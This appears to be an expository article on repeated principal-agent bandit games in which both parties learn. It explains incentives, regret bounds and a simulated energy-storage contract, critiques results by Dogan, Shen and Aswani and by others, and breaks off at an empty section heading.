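# Repeated principal-agent games in which both sides learn

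## What is a repeated principal-agent game, and what changes when both sides learn?

A repeated principal-agent game models two parties who interact many times and want different things. The agent chooses among options in its own interest, and the principal is affected by that choice. Before each choice, the principal tries to influence the agent by promising payments that depend on which option the agent picks. Economists have long used such models to study employment and insurance, mostly assuming that the agent knows how much each option is worth to it. In newer models, which combine this economics with machine learning theory, neither party knows at the start what any option is worth, and both have to learn as they play.

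*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) gives some examples. A clinic pays patients to take their medication as prescribed. A government pays landowners to leave forest standing. A shipper pays a haulier to pick up a load instead of driving home empty. In each case, the principal can see what the agent does but not what the agent gains or loses by it, such as how the patient feels, how much income the landowner gives up, or how much profit the haulier makes on the route.

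The agent often does not know its own preferences either. Liu and Ratliff (2024), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, point out that online shoppers rarely understand their own tastes across many products until they have spent a long time trying them. A shop that offers coupons is therefore steering people who are still learning what they like.

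### One round of the game

The agent has K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. The game lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Arm a gives the agent an average reward of μₐ and the principal an average reward of θₐ. Individual rewards vary randomly around these averages and, in the standard version, lie between 0 and 1. Neither party knows any of the averages when play begins.

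1. The principal announces an incentive πₐ(t) for every arm. Most of them are usually zero.
2. The agent sees the offers and plays one arm.
3. That arm produces two separate random rewards, one for the agent and one for the principal.
4. The agent observes its own reward and collects the incentive. The principal observes which arm the agent played and its own reward, and nothing else.

Dogan and colleagues speak of hidden rewards because the principal cannot see the agent's reward. Economists would class this as adverse selection, in which one party has information that the other lacks, as opposed to moral hazard, in which the principal cannot see what the agent does. The principal has to infer the agent's preferences from its choices alone. If an agent that knows its own averages takes arm 2 when the principal offers 0.1 for it and nothing for the others, the principal can conclude only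 that arm 2 is worth at most 0.1 less to the agent than its favourite. The principal can learn only the differences between the agent's averages, because adding the same amount to all of them would not change any of the agent's choices.

The models differ in which incentives they charge to the principal. In Liu and Ratliff's version, the principal pays only for the arm that the agent plays, so a refused offer costs nothing in itself. *When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) subtracts every incentive on the list from the principal's result, whether or not the agent took it up.

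### Bandits, exploration and regret

Without the payments, a single learner choosing among K arms faces a multi-armed bandit problem. Each play earns a reward and gives the learner information about that arm. Exploitation means playing the arm that looks best so far, and exploration means playing another arm to learn more about it. A learner that explores too little may settle on a poor arm because a good one happened to give low rewards at first, while a learner that explores too much keeps giving up rewards it already knows how to get.

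Both parties face this dilemma in the principal-agent game, but only the agent can choose actions freely. The principal cannot act itself, so it explores by paying the agent to try different actions. It must also learn both its own average rewards and the agent's, although it observes only its own rewards.

The usual measure of success is regret, the total shortfall over T rounds against some stated benchmark. For the principal this is

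regret = sum over all rounds of [benchmark result − (θ of the arm played − incentive paid)].

The principal loses some payoff while learning, so some regret is unavoidable, and theorists study how fast it grows with the number of rounds, T. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. For example, a regret of √T means an average shortfall of 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. If regret grows in proportion to T, the principal may still be losing as much per round at the end as at the start.

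### The price of an arm

Suppose first that the agent is fully informed: it knows its own averages and always plays the arm with the highest μₐ + πₐ. Left to itself it plays its favourite. To move it to arm a, the principal has to make up the difference, and the smallest payment that does so is the minimum incentive:

minimum incentive for arm a = (highest μ of any arm) − μₐ.

In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) base their analysis on the payment that makes the agent indifferent between arm a and its favourite arm. In practice, the principal pays slightly more than this so that the agent chooses arm a.

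This example has three arms. The first five columns of figures describe a fully informed agent. The last two show what happens if the agent wrongly believes that arm 1 is worth 0.8 to it.

| Arm | Agent's average μ | Principal's average θ | Minimum incentive | Principal's net result | Sum μ + θ | Minimum incentive if the agent rates arm 1 at 0.8 | Principal's net result then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
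| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the agent is fully informed, the principal does best to pay for arm 2, even though arm 3 gives the principal a higher reward and the agent prefers arm 1. Arm 2 also has the highest combined reward. The principal's net reward from arm a is θₐ minus the minimum incentive. This equals (μₐ + θₐ) minus the agent's highest average reward. That last term is the same for every arm, so a principal that cares only about itself picks the arm that is best for the two together. The principal also keeps the whole gain, because the agent ends up with about 0.6 whichever arm the principal pays for, and it could have had that alone. Two parties who are still learning can miss this joint optimum, and the shortfall in their combined reward is their welfare regret.

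The principal does not know these prices at the start, but it can easily find them when the agent is fully informed, because such an agent always responds to the same offer in the same way. Suppose the principal offers 0.5 for arm 2, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the agent accepts each time. If the agent goes back to arm 1 when the principal offers 0.0625, the price lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, and each further offer halves that range. Scheid and colleagues use a search of this kind, with about log₂T trial offers for each arm. In a game of 1,000 rounds, that means ten offers per arm, which determine the price to within about a thousandth.

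### What changes when the agent is learning too

A learning agent acts on estimates of its average reward from each arm. The simplest kind, the greedy learning agent, keeps a running average of its rewards from each arm and plays the arm with the highest estimate plus incentive. It never plays an arm just to learn about it. An exploratory learning agent usually does the same but sometimes plays another arm, with a probability that falls over the course of the game. For both, the price of an arm is the highest current estimate minus the estimate for that arm. This price can change every time the agent plays, and the principal sees neither the estimates nor the changes.

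Suppose a lucky run on arm 1 has led the agent to rate it at 0.8, while it rates the other two arms correctly. The principal has worked out that arm 2 should cost 0.1 and offers slightly more. With that offer, the agent values arm 2 at just over 0.6, so it still plays arm 1. The principal gets 0.1 instead of the 0.4 it expected, a loss of 0.3 in that round. (If it also had to pay for refused offers, it would lose 0.4.) To get the agent to play arm 2, the principal now has to offer 0.3, which leaves it with 0.2 instead of 0.4.

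The agent profits from overestimating arm 1. It collects 0.5 from arm 2 and 0.3 from the principal, for a total of 0.8, whereas a correct estimate would have earned it 0.6. An agent that knew the truth but behaved as if arm 1 were worth 0.8 would collect the same. Economists call the extra 0.2 an information rent, which is what an agent earns above its minimum because it knows something the principal does not. The principal sees the same refusals whether the agent is mistaken or bluffing, and Dogan and colleagues accept that it cannot prevent bluffing when rewards are hidden.

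How long the mistake lasts depends on what the agent plays next. A greedy agent revises its estimate of an arm only when it plays that arm. Once the principal discovers that 0.3 works and keeps offering it, the agent plays arm 2 in every round, so its estimate of arm 1 stays at 0.8 to the end. The principal overpays by 0.2 each round, or 200 over 1,000 rounds, and the total grows in proportion to T.

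The principal can correct the agent's estimate by not paying for a while. Suppose the agent's estimate of 0.8 for arm 1 rests on five plays. If the principal withdraws its offer for 15 rounds, the agent plays arm 1 each time, and with average luck its estimate falls to 0.65. The principal earns 0.1 instead of 0.2 per round, so it gives up 1.5 in total. Afterwards it has to pay only 0.15 instead of 0.3 to get the agent to play arm 2, and it recovers the 1.5 within ten rounds. But to use this remedy, the principal would have to know that the agent is mistaken, and it has only seen the agent refuse an offer.

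A larger mistake would partly correct itself. If the agent rated arm 1 above 0.9, the principal would have to pay it more than 0.4 to play arm 2, and would keep less than the 0.1 it gets from arm 1 without paying. A principal that considered only the current round would stop paying, and the agent would play arm 1 and lower its estimate. Once the estimate fell to about 0.9, the payments would resume, the agent would return to arm 2, and its estimate of arm 1 would stop changing.

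Mistakes in the other direction can last just as long. Liu and Ratliff construct a case with two arms, where arm 1 gives the agent a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, arm 2 does so with probability 0.9, and both otherwise give nothing. The agent starts with both estimates at zero. In the first round the principal pays it to play arm 1, which has a one in ten chance of giving a reward. Suppose it does, and the principal then offers only a vanishingly small incentive for arm 2. The agent's estimate of arm 1 sinks towards 0.1 as it keeps playing that arm, but the first success keeps the estimate above zero. Its estimate of arm 2 stays at zero because it never tries that arm. The agent therefore plays the worse arm for the rest of the game and forgoes an average of 0.8 a round. An offer for arm 2 just above the agent's current estimate of arm 1 would have got the agent to try arm 2, and would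 very probably have ended the mistake at once.

Whether the principal in the three-arm example has any regret depends on the benchmark. Dogan and colleagues measure against an oracle that knows all the true averages and deals with a fully informed agent. That oracle earns 0.4 a round, so a principal that pays 0.3 for arm 2 falls 0.2 short every round. Liu and Ratliff measure against the best the principal could do in each round given the agent's current estimates. That best is 0.2, so the same principal has no regret. The second benchmark is reasonable for judging how well the principal tracks a moving price, but it leaves out the loss caused by a frozen estimate, so regret can be low even when that loss is large.

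### Why small mistakes cost the principal so much

In the round where the offer of 0.1 failed, the agent played arm 1 and earned 0.6 on average. Had it accepted, it would have earned 0.5 plus the incentive, or slightly more than 0.6. The agent lost almost nothing by this error, but the principal lost 0.3. This can happen whenever a principal pays the minimum incentive, which by construction leaves the agent almost indifferent. A very small error of judgement is then enough to change the agent's choice, and the principal's loss does not depend on the size of the error.

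The principal can protect itself against errors in the agent's estimates by adding a margin to the incentive. If each estimate lies within β of the truth, the difference between two of them can be wrong by at most 2β, so an incentive slightly more than 2β above the true minimum always works. With β = 0.05, the principal in the example would offer just over 0.2 for arm 2 and keep just under 0.3. It would give up 0.1 in every round to avoid losing 0.3 in some of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent would otherwise choose another arm. Early in the game, when estimates are poor, the margin can cancel the principal's entire gain.

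Game theorists study this problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The standard solution assumes that the follower always finds its best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The most the leader can earn under that assumption is its Stackelberg value, which is 0.4 for the principal above. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) stress in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that this value is fragile, because a follower that falls even slightly short of its best response may choose something far worse for the leader. They study a more cautious leader, which assumes the follower may choose any response within δ of its best and prepares for the most harmful of these. Under a mild condition on the game, and for small δ, this leader falls short of its Stackelberg value only by an amount proportional to δ. In the three-arm example, the principal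 offers 0.1 + δ for arm 2 and keeps 0.4 − δ.

*Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that in almost all games, the leader's best commitment is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it is a random mixture of actions. A leader can adjust a mixture until the follower is only just willing to go along, much as a principal adjusts an incentive. The stable case corresponds to one where the agent's favourite arm is already the best for the principal by a comfortable margin, so the principal doesn't need to pay. When the principal does need to pay, the smallest payment that works is right at the point where the agent would switch arms.

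### The sequential externality

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that one party's activity creates for another without compensation, as when a factory pollutes a river and people downstream bear the damage. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) distinguishes two kinds that arise when people act in turn. A payoff externality changes someone else's result directly, while an information externality changes it by influencing what that person does.

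When the principal and the agent are both learning, each affects what the other earns and what the other learns. The agent's choice of arm determines what the principal earns in that round and is the principal's only evidence about the agent. The principal's offer changes what the agent earns and determines which arm the agent learns more about. The incentive pays the agent for choosing an arm, but not for the information that choice produces. In the three-arm example, the principal paid the agent to choose arm 2 and the agent did, but the payment didn't account for the agent having stopped learning about arm 1.

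The term "two-sided sequential externality" comes from *When the Agent Learns Too*, by Dogan and colleagues. The agent's imperfect knowledge imposes extra costs on the principal, while the principal's incentives make the decision problem harder for an agent that does not yet know its own rewards. The externality is sequential because the two move in turn, so each round affects the next offer and the next choice. Other work uses the idea more broadly. For example, *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (2024) examines how the joint result changes when two learners with conflicting interests act independently, and how transfers between them can restore it.

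The agent's errors and experiments lead to refused offers and inflated prices, and they distort the record of choices from which the principal learns. Dogan and colleagues conclude that the principal can reliably estimate the agent's rewards only after the agent has mostly learned them itself. The principal's offers also affect what the agent learns, because each change in them changes which arm looks best and therefore which arm the agent samples. A steady payment can keep the agent away from the one arm it is wrong about, or a well-placed payment can get it to try an arm it would otherwise never have sampled.

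## What does the agent's learning cost the principal?

Even when the agent knows its own rewards perfectly, the principal loses something because it must still learn its own average rewards and the agent's prices. The loss caused by the agent's learning is whatever the principal loses beyond this baseline.

### The baseline: an agent that knows its own rewards

Scheid and colleagues' algorithm, IPA (Incentivized Principal-Agent Algorithm), deals with the two unknowns one after the other, starting with the prices. The principal narrows down each price by repeated halving, as in the earlier example, and needs about log₂T offers to reach a range of width 1/T. It then takes the upper end of the range and adds another 1/T to rule out ties. The resulting offer exceeds the true minimum by at most 2/T, so the principal overpays by no more than 2 over the whole game.

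Once the principal knows the prices, it faces an ordinary bandit problem, because the agent plays whichever arm the principal pays for and the principal receives its reward minus a known price. It can therefore use any standard bandit algorithm. Scheid and colleagues use UCB, which favours arms whose average could still plausibly be high. The principal's regret against an oracle that knows all the averages is then at most of order √(KT log T), plus a term of order K log T for the price search. If the best arm leads the others by a clear gap, the regret grows only with log T.

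A learner that could choose the arms itself would face nearly the same bound. So apart from the payments themselves, the principal loses very little from not knowing a fully informed agent's rewards. With the three arms of the earlier example and a million rounds, the price search takes 60 rounds and loses the principal less than 100 in total. The bandit term √(KT log T) is about 6,400, even before multiplying by its constant.

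The result extends to games in which the options change from round to round. Scheid and colleagues describe each option by a list of d numbers and assume that each side's average reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights the principal does not know. Regret is of order d√T log T. In that setting, even a learner with no agent to persuade cannot do better than order d√T.

*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Unobserved Agent Rewards and Perfect-Knowledge Agents* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies the same kind of agent but uses random offers instead of a search. Each choice shows that the chosen arm's reward plus its incentive was worth at least as much to the agent as any other arm's reward plus incentive. The principal looks for a set of average rewards consistent with all the choices so far. It occasionally offers a random incentive for every arm to rule out more wrong estimates.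 In the other rounds, it pays the estimated minimum needed for the agent to choose the most profitable arm, plus a safety margin.

They state a regret bound of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm as they describe it. The principal makes a random offer in round t with probability m/t, so the number of random offers grows only with log T. With m = 30, as in their simulations, the principal makes about 250 random offers in 40,000 rounds, and a game ten times as long adds only about 70. The margin shrinks with the square root of this number, which seems far too slow for a total overpayment of order √T. Scheid and colleagues also point out that this bound grows exponentially with the number of arms, K, while the bound for their own algorithm, IPA, grows with √K. IPA is therefore the safer source for the √T baseline.

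Both results assume that the agent acts on its true rewards. A fully informed agent that doesn't can be expensive for the principal. In an example from Dogan and colleagues, four arms are worth 0, 4, 3 and 6 to the agent and 1, 8, 7 and 2 to the principal. If the agent is honest, the principal pays it 2.1 to choose the second arm and keeps 5.9. If the agent acts as though the fourth arm were worth 7.8 to it, the principal pays 3.9 for the same choice and keeps 4.1.

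### Why mistakes defeat the price search

Binary search relies on every answer being right. In the three-arm example, arm 2 should cost 0.1. Suppose the agent overestimates arm 1 at 0.8 while the principal is searching. It refuses an offer of 0.25 for arm 2, so the principal rules out every price below 0.25, including the correct one, and settles on about 0.3. An agent that explores will eventually correct its estimate of arm 1, but the principal will keep paying about 0.3 because it never returns to the prices it ruled out.

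The opposite mistake can cost the principal more. If the agent underrates arm 1 at 0.55 during the search, the principal settles on a price of about 0.05. Once the agent learns that arm 1 is worth more, it refuses that offer every time, and the principal earns 0.1 a round instead of 0.4.

The principal also can't rely on finding average rewards that fit every choice, because an agent that is still learning may refuse an offer in one round and accept a smaller one later. No fixed set of rewards is consistent with both choices, so the principal gets no estimate.

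### An estimate that tolerates mistakes

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *Estimating and Incentivizing Imperfect-Knowledge Agents with Hidden Rewards*, replace the strict requirement with a measure of how badly each guess fits. For any guess at the agent's averages, the principal can work out how much the agent would have given up in each past round if the guess were right. This amount is called the slack:

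slack in a round = (highest guessed reward plus incentive of any arm) − (guessed reward plus incentive of the arm played).

The slack is zero if the agent's choice was the best one according to the guess, and positive otherwise. The estimator adds up the slack over all past rounds and picks the guess with the smallest total. Finding that guess is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

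Suppose the principal has made five offers for arm 2 and none for the other arms. The true price is 0.1, and the agent has wrongly refused an offer of 0.20. The table shows the slack under three guesses at the price.

| Offer for arm 2 | Agent plays | Slack if the price is 0.10 | Slack if the price is 0.13 | Slack if the price is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | arm 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | arm 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
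| 0.15 | arm 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | arm 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.30 | arm 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

No price fits all five choices. The total is smallest for prices between 0.12 and 0.15, so one wrong refusal has pushed the estimate up only slightly, but it has made a wrong price look better than the true one. The principal needs more evidence before the true price looks best, and most of the cost comes from collecting it.

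The agent's choices reveal only the differences between its averages, so the estimator sets the average for arm 1 to zero and measures the others relative to it. The principal loses no information it needs, because a minimum incentive is itself a difference between two averages.

### How often the agent may be wrong

No estimator could work if the agent kept choosing at random. Dogan and colleagues therefore limit how often it makes mistakes, but they do not prescribe how it learns. A mistake here means playing an arm other than the one that is truly best for the agent, given its average rewards and the current offers. Their Assumption 2 is that, after an initial period, the probability of a mistake in round t is at most

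k × √(log 2t) / √t,

where k is at least 1 and is larger for agents that learn more slowly. They prove that the assumption holds for an exploratory learning agent that tries a random arm with a probability proportional to 1/√t, provided that the principal uses their incentive policy.

The agent's initial learning period ends when this limit first falls below 1, which happens at round 729 when k = 10. Until then, the assumption allows the agent to be wrong every time, and such an agent's choices could be consistent with any rewards. The guarantee for the principal's estimates therefore starts only after this period. The regret bound includes a term for the wait, equal to the length of the period times the most the principal can earn on average in a round.

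Mistakes remain common for a long time afterwards. With k = 10, the assumption still allows the agent to be wrong 31% of the time at round 10,000 and about 4% of the time at round one million. The policy works for many kinds of agent, but the principal has to know roughly how fast its own agent learns, because calculating the safety margin requires k or at least an upper limit on it.

### Where the exponent 11/12 comes from

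In round t, the principal in this model offers random incentives for all arms with probability proportional to t^(w − 1/2), where w is a number it chooses in advance. By then it has made roughly t^(1/2 + w) random offers, so a larger w means more of them. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the best estimated net result and offers the estimated minimum incentive plus a margin of 2β, where β is the largest error it expects in any of its estimates.

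How small β can be depends on how quickly the evidence exposes a wrong guess. Take a guess that is wrong by β about some arm. According to the proof, a random offer brings out the error with a probability of at least order β². When it does, the guess collects slack of order β. On average, then, each random offer adds slack of order β³, and after t rounds the wrong guess has collected at least

β³ × t^(1/2 + w).

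The true averages collect slack too, because the agent makes mistakes. If the probability of a mistake falls as 1/√t, the expected number of mistakes by round t is of order √t, leaving out logarithms. The estimator can be relied on to prefer the truth only if the wrong guess has collected more slack than that:

β³ × t^(1/2 + w) > t^(1/2), which means β > t^(−w/3).

With a fully informed agent, the correct guess never accumulates slack, so one contradiction is enough to reject a wrong one. The same number of random offers would reduce β to about t^(−1/4 − w/2). For w = 1/4, ignoring constants and logarithms, β after 10,000 rounds is about 0.03 with a fully informed agent and 0.46 with a learning one.

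Because of this uncertainty, the principal may overpay by up to 4β in every ordinary round. It adds 2β on purpose, and its estimate of the price can be too high by another 2β. Summing t^(−w/3) over T rounds gives a total of order T^(1 − w/3). The main losses in the regret bound, again without logarithms, are as follows.

| Source of loss | Growth with T | Growth when w is close to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
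| Paying more than the minimum | T^(1 − w/3) | T^(11/12) |
| Making random offers | T^(1/2 + w) | T^(3/4) |
| The agent playing the wrong arm | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Waiting for the agent to learn | constant | constant |

A larger w reduces the first loss and increases the second. If only these losses mattered, the principal would choose w = 3/8, where both grow as T^(7/8). Dogan and colleagues require w to be below 1/4 but do not explicitly explain why. The limit comes from their proof, in the appendix, that an exploratory agent satisfies the assumption about mistakes.

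By round t, such an agent has tried each arm on its own initiative about √t times. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the agent's estimates are off by about t^(−1/4). If a random offer leaves the agent almost indifferent between two arms, an error of that size can make it choose the wrong one. A random offer leads to such a mistake with probability of order t^(−1/4). The principal's deliberate offers rarely do, because they include a margin that keeps the agent from being nearly indifferent.

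Random offers occur with a probability of order t^(w − 1/2). Multiplying the two gives the overall rate of mistakes that they cause:

t^(−1/4) × t^(w − 1/2) = t^(w − 3/4).

The assumption permits a rate of t^(−1/2), so w must stay just below 1/4. If the principal made random offers more often, it would gather more evidence but also provoke more mistakes than the proof allows. Setting w = 1/4 in T^(1 − w/3) would give T^(11/12). Because w is slightly smaller, Dogan and colleagues add an arbitrarily small amount to the exponent.

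### What the bound means for the principal

Regret of order T^(11/12) is barely sublinear. The average shortfall per round falls as T^(−1/12), so the game has to be 4,096 times as long for the shortfall to halve. With regret of order √T, the game only has to be four times as long.

Very little of this loss comes from the agent playing the wrong arm. Those mistakes add only about √T in total, the same order as the principal would lose with a fully informed agent. The larger loss is indirect. Because the agent sometimes chooses wrongly, the principal can't trust any single choice, so its estimates improve slowly and it has to pay a large margin even in rounds when the agent would have chosen correctly for less.

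The exponent is an upper limit on the principal's loss. Dogan and colleagues do not show that every principal must lose this much, and later algorithms achieve a better rate. Their proof is also looser than it needs to be in two places. When they calculate how likely a random offer is to expose a wrong guess, they drop a term proportional to β and keep one proportional to β², which is much smaller when β is small. If they had kept the larger term, the same steps would allow a margin of order t^(−w/2) and an exponent of 7/8, even with w below 1/4. They also assume that every mistake by the agent adds the largest slack it could cause, although a mistake the agent makes because it is nearly indifferent adds very little.

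The number of arms is a further problem. The proof that random offers expose errors relies on rounds in which the two arms in question happen to get high offers and all the others get low ones. Such rounds become exponentially rarer as arms are added, and the constant in the safety margin grows exponentially too.

### A simulated market for stored energy

Dogan and colleagues tested their policy on a simulated contract between a utility company and an aggregator, a firm that pools the spare capacity of many home batteries and electric cars. For each hour, the utility (the principal) posts payments for different amounts of reserve capacity, and the aggregator decides how much to set aside. The arms are ranges of capacity. Both companies' profits vary randomly with the weather, demand and market prices.

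The simulations used 5 and 10 arms and five horizons from 1,000 to 40,000 rounds, with each setting repeated five times. The simulated aggregator chose at random for about the first 100 rounds and then explored less and less. The utility used w = 1/5 and made random offers for about the first 214 rounds, then with probability 5/t^0.3 in round t.

The utility's final estimates of the aggregator's average profits were close to the truth with either number of arms. In longer contracts its payments also came closer to those of an oracle that knows all the averages, though they were harder to get right with 10 arms than with 5. Cumulative regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, which Dogan and colleagues take as support for their theorem. (With w = 1/5, the theorem gives an exponent of 14/15, slightly worse than 11/12.)

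The experiment doesn't isolate the cost of the agent's learning, because it didn't test the same contracts with a fully informed aggregator. The shape of the regret curve is also weak evidence for the theorem. The formula gives about 800 random offers in a game of 1,000 rounds and about 11,800 in a game of 40,000, so their share falls from 80% to 30%. Since random offers add a lot of regret, this alone would lower the average regret, however well the estimator worked.

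The simulated utility cannot have used the theorem's safety margin either. With five arms and the simulation's profit ranges, the formula gives a margin in the trillions, while the largest payment the utility could make was 60. Dogan and colleagues do not report what margin they used instead. For contracts of this length, the regret bound is far larger than the most the utility could lose.

Their published settings also allow a comparison between the policy and paying nothing. With five arms, the oracle pays 10 to move the aggregator from its favourite arm to another, and keeps 16 an hour. Without payments, the aggregator would settle on its favourite, and the utility would keep 15. Perfect incentives therefore add only 1 an hour, or 40,000 over the longest contract.

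Finding them costs the utility far more, because in this model it also pays for the offers that the aggregator refuses. This makes little difference in ordinary rounds, when only one offer is above zero. In a random round, the utility draws a payment between −20 and 60 for each of the five arms, for an average total of 100, compared with 10 for the oracle. Over the 11,800 random rounds, the extra payments come to more than a million.

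The principal can gain more with ten arms. The oracle keeps 61 an hour, against 35 without payments, a difference of about a million over 40,000 rounds. But ten random offers cost 200 on average, and the extra payments come to about two million. Random offers become rarer over time, so a long enough contract would cover their cost. At these rates, the gain from perfect incentives would cover it after about 40 years of hourly contracts with ten arms, and after more than 200,000 years with five.

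## What do the principal's payments do to the agent's learning?

An agent that plays alone only has to find its best arm, so once it is fairly sure that arm 1 beats arm 2, it doesn't matter by how much. With payments, the agent compares rewards plus incentives, and the incentives can differ in every round. To respond correctly to every offer, it has to know how far apart the arms' average rewards are. In the three-arm example, a fully informed agent plays arm 1 with no offers, arm 2 if the principal offers 0.2 for it, and arm 3 if the principal offers 0.5 for it.

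Payments can make the agent need much more data to learn which arm is better. If arm 1's average reward is 0.1 higher than arm 2's and the principal offers 0.09 for playing arm 2, the difference shrinks to 0.01. The number of plays needed to tell two averages apart grows with the inverse square of their difference, so the agent now needs about 100 times as many. But it also loses only 0.01 on average when it chooses the wrong arm.

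Offers that change from round to round also make the usual guarantee for bandit algorithms less useful, because it compares the learner only with the best single arm. If the principal offers 0.2 for arm 2 in every other round, an agent that always plays the same arm earns an average of 0.6 a round, whichever arm it chooses. An agent that plays arm 2 only when the principal pays for it earns 0.65. An agent can therefore have no regret against the best single arm and still earn 0.05 a round less than it could.

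### How often the agent chooses wrongly

Dogan and colleagues work out how often an exploratory learning agent fails to play its truly best arm when the principal uses their incentive policy.

Their Lemma 4 covers ordinary rounds, in which the offer includes the margin of 2β and the agent plays the arm that looks best. Whether the agent accepts depends on four estimates, because the principal and the agent each have one for the arm the principal is paying for and one for the rival arm. The agent refuses only if the four errors add up to more than 2β, so at least one must exceed β/2. The probability of an error that large is of order 1/t for the agent's estimates and at most of order 1/√t for the principal's.

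The margin is expensive for the principal, but it helps the agent by putting one arm so far ahead that the agent chooses correctly even if its estimates are somewhat wrong. If the principal has misjudged the agent's rewards, however, its offer may leave two arms almost level, which makes the agent more likely to pick the wrong one.

Lemma 5 covers rounds with random offers, in which the agent errs only if the difference between two offers falls between the true gap in the arms' values and the gap the agent believes in. For example, arm 1 may be worth 0.1 more than arm 2 while the agent thinks it is worth 0.3 more. If the offer for arm 2 is 0.2 higher than the offer for arm 1, the agent wrongly plays arm 1. If it is 0.05 or 0.4 higher, the agent chooses correctly despite its misjudgement.

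Proposition 8 combines these cases with the rounds in which the agent tries an arm at random. The table omits constants and logarithms, and w again sets how often the principal makes random offers.

| Type of round | How often it occurs | Chance of a mistake | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tries a random arm | t^(−1/2) | up to 1 | t^(−1/2) |
| Principal makes random offers | t^(w − 1/2) | t^(−1/4) | t^(w − 3/4) |
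| Principal makes an ordinary offer | most rounds | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2) |

When w is below 1/4, no contribution exceeds t^(−1/2), and the overall error rate is of order √(log 2t)/√t. This rate depends on how often each side explores and how far its estimates are from the truth.

The principal learns from the agent's choices, and the quality of those choices depends on how much the principal has learned. Dogan and colleagues use induction to avoid a circular argument. If the agent's error rate has stayed within the limit in all earlier rounds, the principal's estimates are good enough to keep it within the limit in the next one.

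The proof counts only the arms the agent tries on its own initiative. With the settings of the energy simulation, the agent makes about 1,900 random choices in the first 10,000 rounds, while the principal makes random offers in about 4,400. Those offers also lead the agent to play different arms, and it learns from the results.

A rough calculation suggests that this affects the principal's regret bound. If the random offers give every arm a fixed share of the plays, the agent's estimates are off by only about t^(−1/4 − w/2). The mistakes caused by random offers then occur at a rate of t^(w/2 − 3/4), which stays within the limit for any w below 1/2. The principal could then choose w = 3/8, which would lower the exponent in the bound from 11/12 to 7/8.

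### How payments can rescue a greedy agent

Payments can have a lasting effect on a greedy learning agent by getting it to sample arms it would otherwise ignore. Suppose arm 1 succeeds half the time, arm 2 succeeds 70% of the time, and each success is worth 1 to the agent. The agent starts by playing each arm once. There is a 15% chance that arm 1 succeeds and arm 2 fails, in which case the agent estimates arm 2's value at zero. Its estimate for arm 1 later settles near 0.5 and never reaches zero, so without payments the agent never tries arm 2 again and loses 0.2 per round on average.

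More initial data helps only to a limited extent, because arm 2 only has to look worse than arm 1 for the agent to abandon it. In ten initial plays, arm 2 has only about a six-in-a-million chance of failing every time, but about a 5% chance of succeeding at most four times. After four or fewer successes, the agent abandons arm 2 for good unless its average for arm 1 falls to the same level. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that after N plays of each arm, the chance of such a permanent failure is still at least of order 1/√N if the two arms are close.

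Their agents are newcomers who each choose once and see all earlier results, so together they act as one greedy learner with a perfect memory. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) lets each newcomer make several choices in a row, which gives the newcomer a reason to explore for its own benefit. With two arms and a small cost for each play, the agents can still fail permanently, whatever their initial beliefs about the arms.

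Greedy learning succeeds in some problems where playing one arm reveals enough about the others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the example of two arms whose average rewards add up to a known total.

In the two-arm example, a principal can pay the agent to collect the samples it lacks. Suppose the principal earns 0.2 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2 and, for simplicity, that it knows the agent's estimates. The agent's estimate of arm 1 has settled at 0.5. The table shows one possible course of events, starting with the unlucky first play of arm 2.

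| Plays of arm 2 so far | Latest reward | Agent's estimate of arm 2 | Price of the next play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | just above 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Each purchase changes the agent's estimate, which changes the next price. After the principal has paid about 1.17 in total, the agent prefers arm 2 without being paid. The average total over all possible outcomes is about 1.1. As a result, the agent earns 0.7 a round instead of 0.5, and the principal earns 0.6 instead of 0.2.

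A principal that looked only at the current round would never start. The first purchase leaves it with 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, while it gets 0.2 from arm 1 for nothing. By the benchmark that Liu and Ratliff use, a principal that left this agent stuck forever would have no regret. (Their algorithm avoids the trap because it keeps paying for inferior arms from time to time.)

Stopping payments too early causes a similar problem. If the first purchases go badly, the price stays high and the principal may give up, leaving the agent's low estimate unchanged. If they go well, the agent keeps playing the arm and corrects any overestimate. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates.

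As the agent gathers data, each play the principal pays for changes the agent's estimates less. One more reward can move an arm's average by at most 0.1 after nine plays and by at most 0.01 after 99. But the payment needed to get the agent to play an arm depends on the agent's estimates for both that arm and its rival, and Liu and Ratliff show that one lucky reward from the rival can push this payment above the range the principal is searching.

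### When payments distort the feedback

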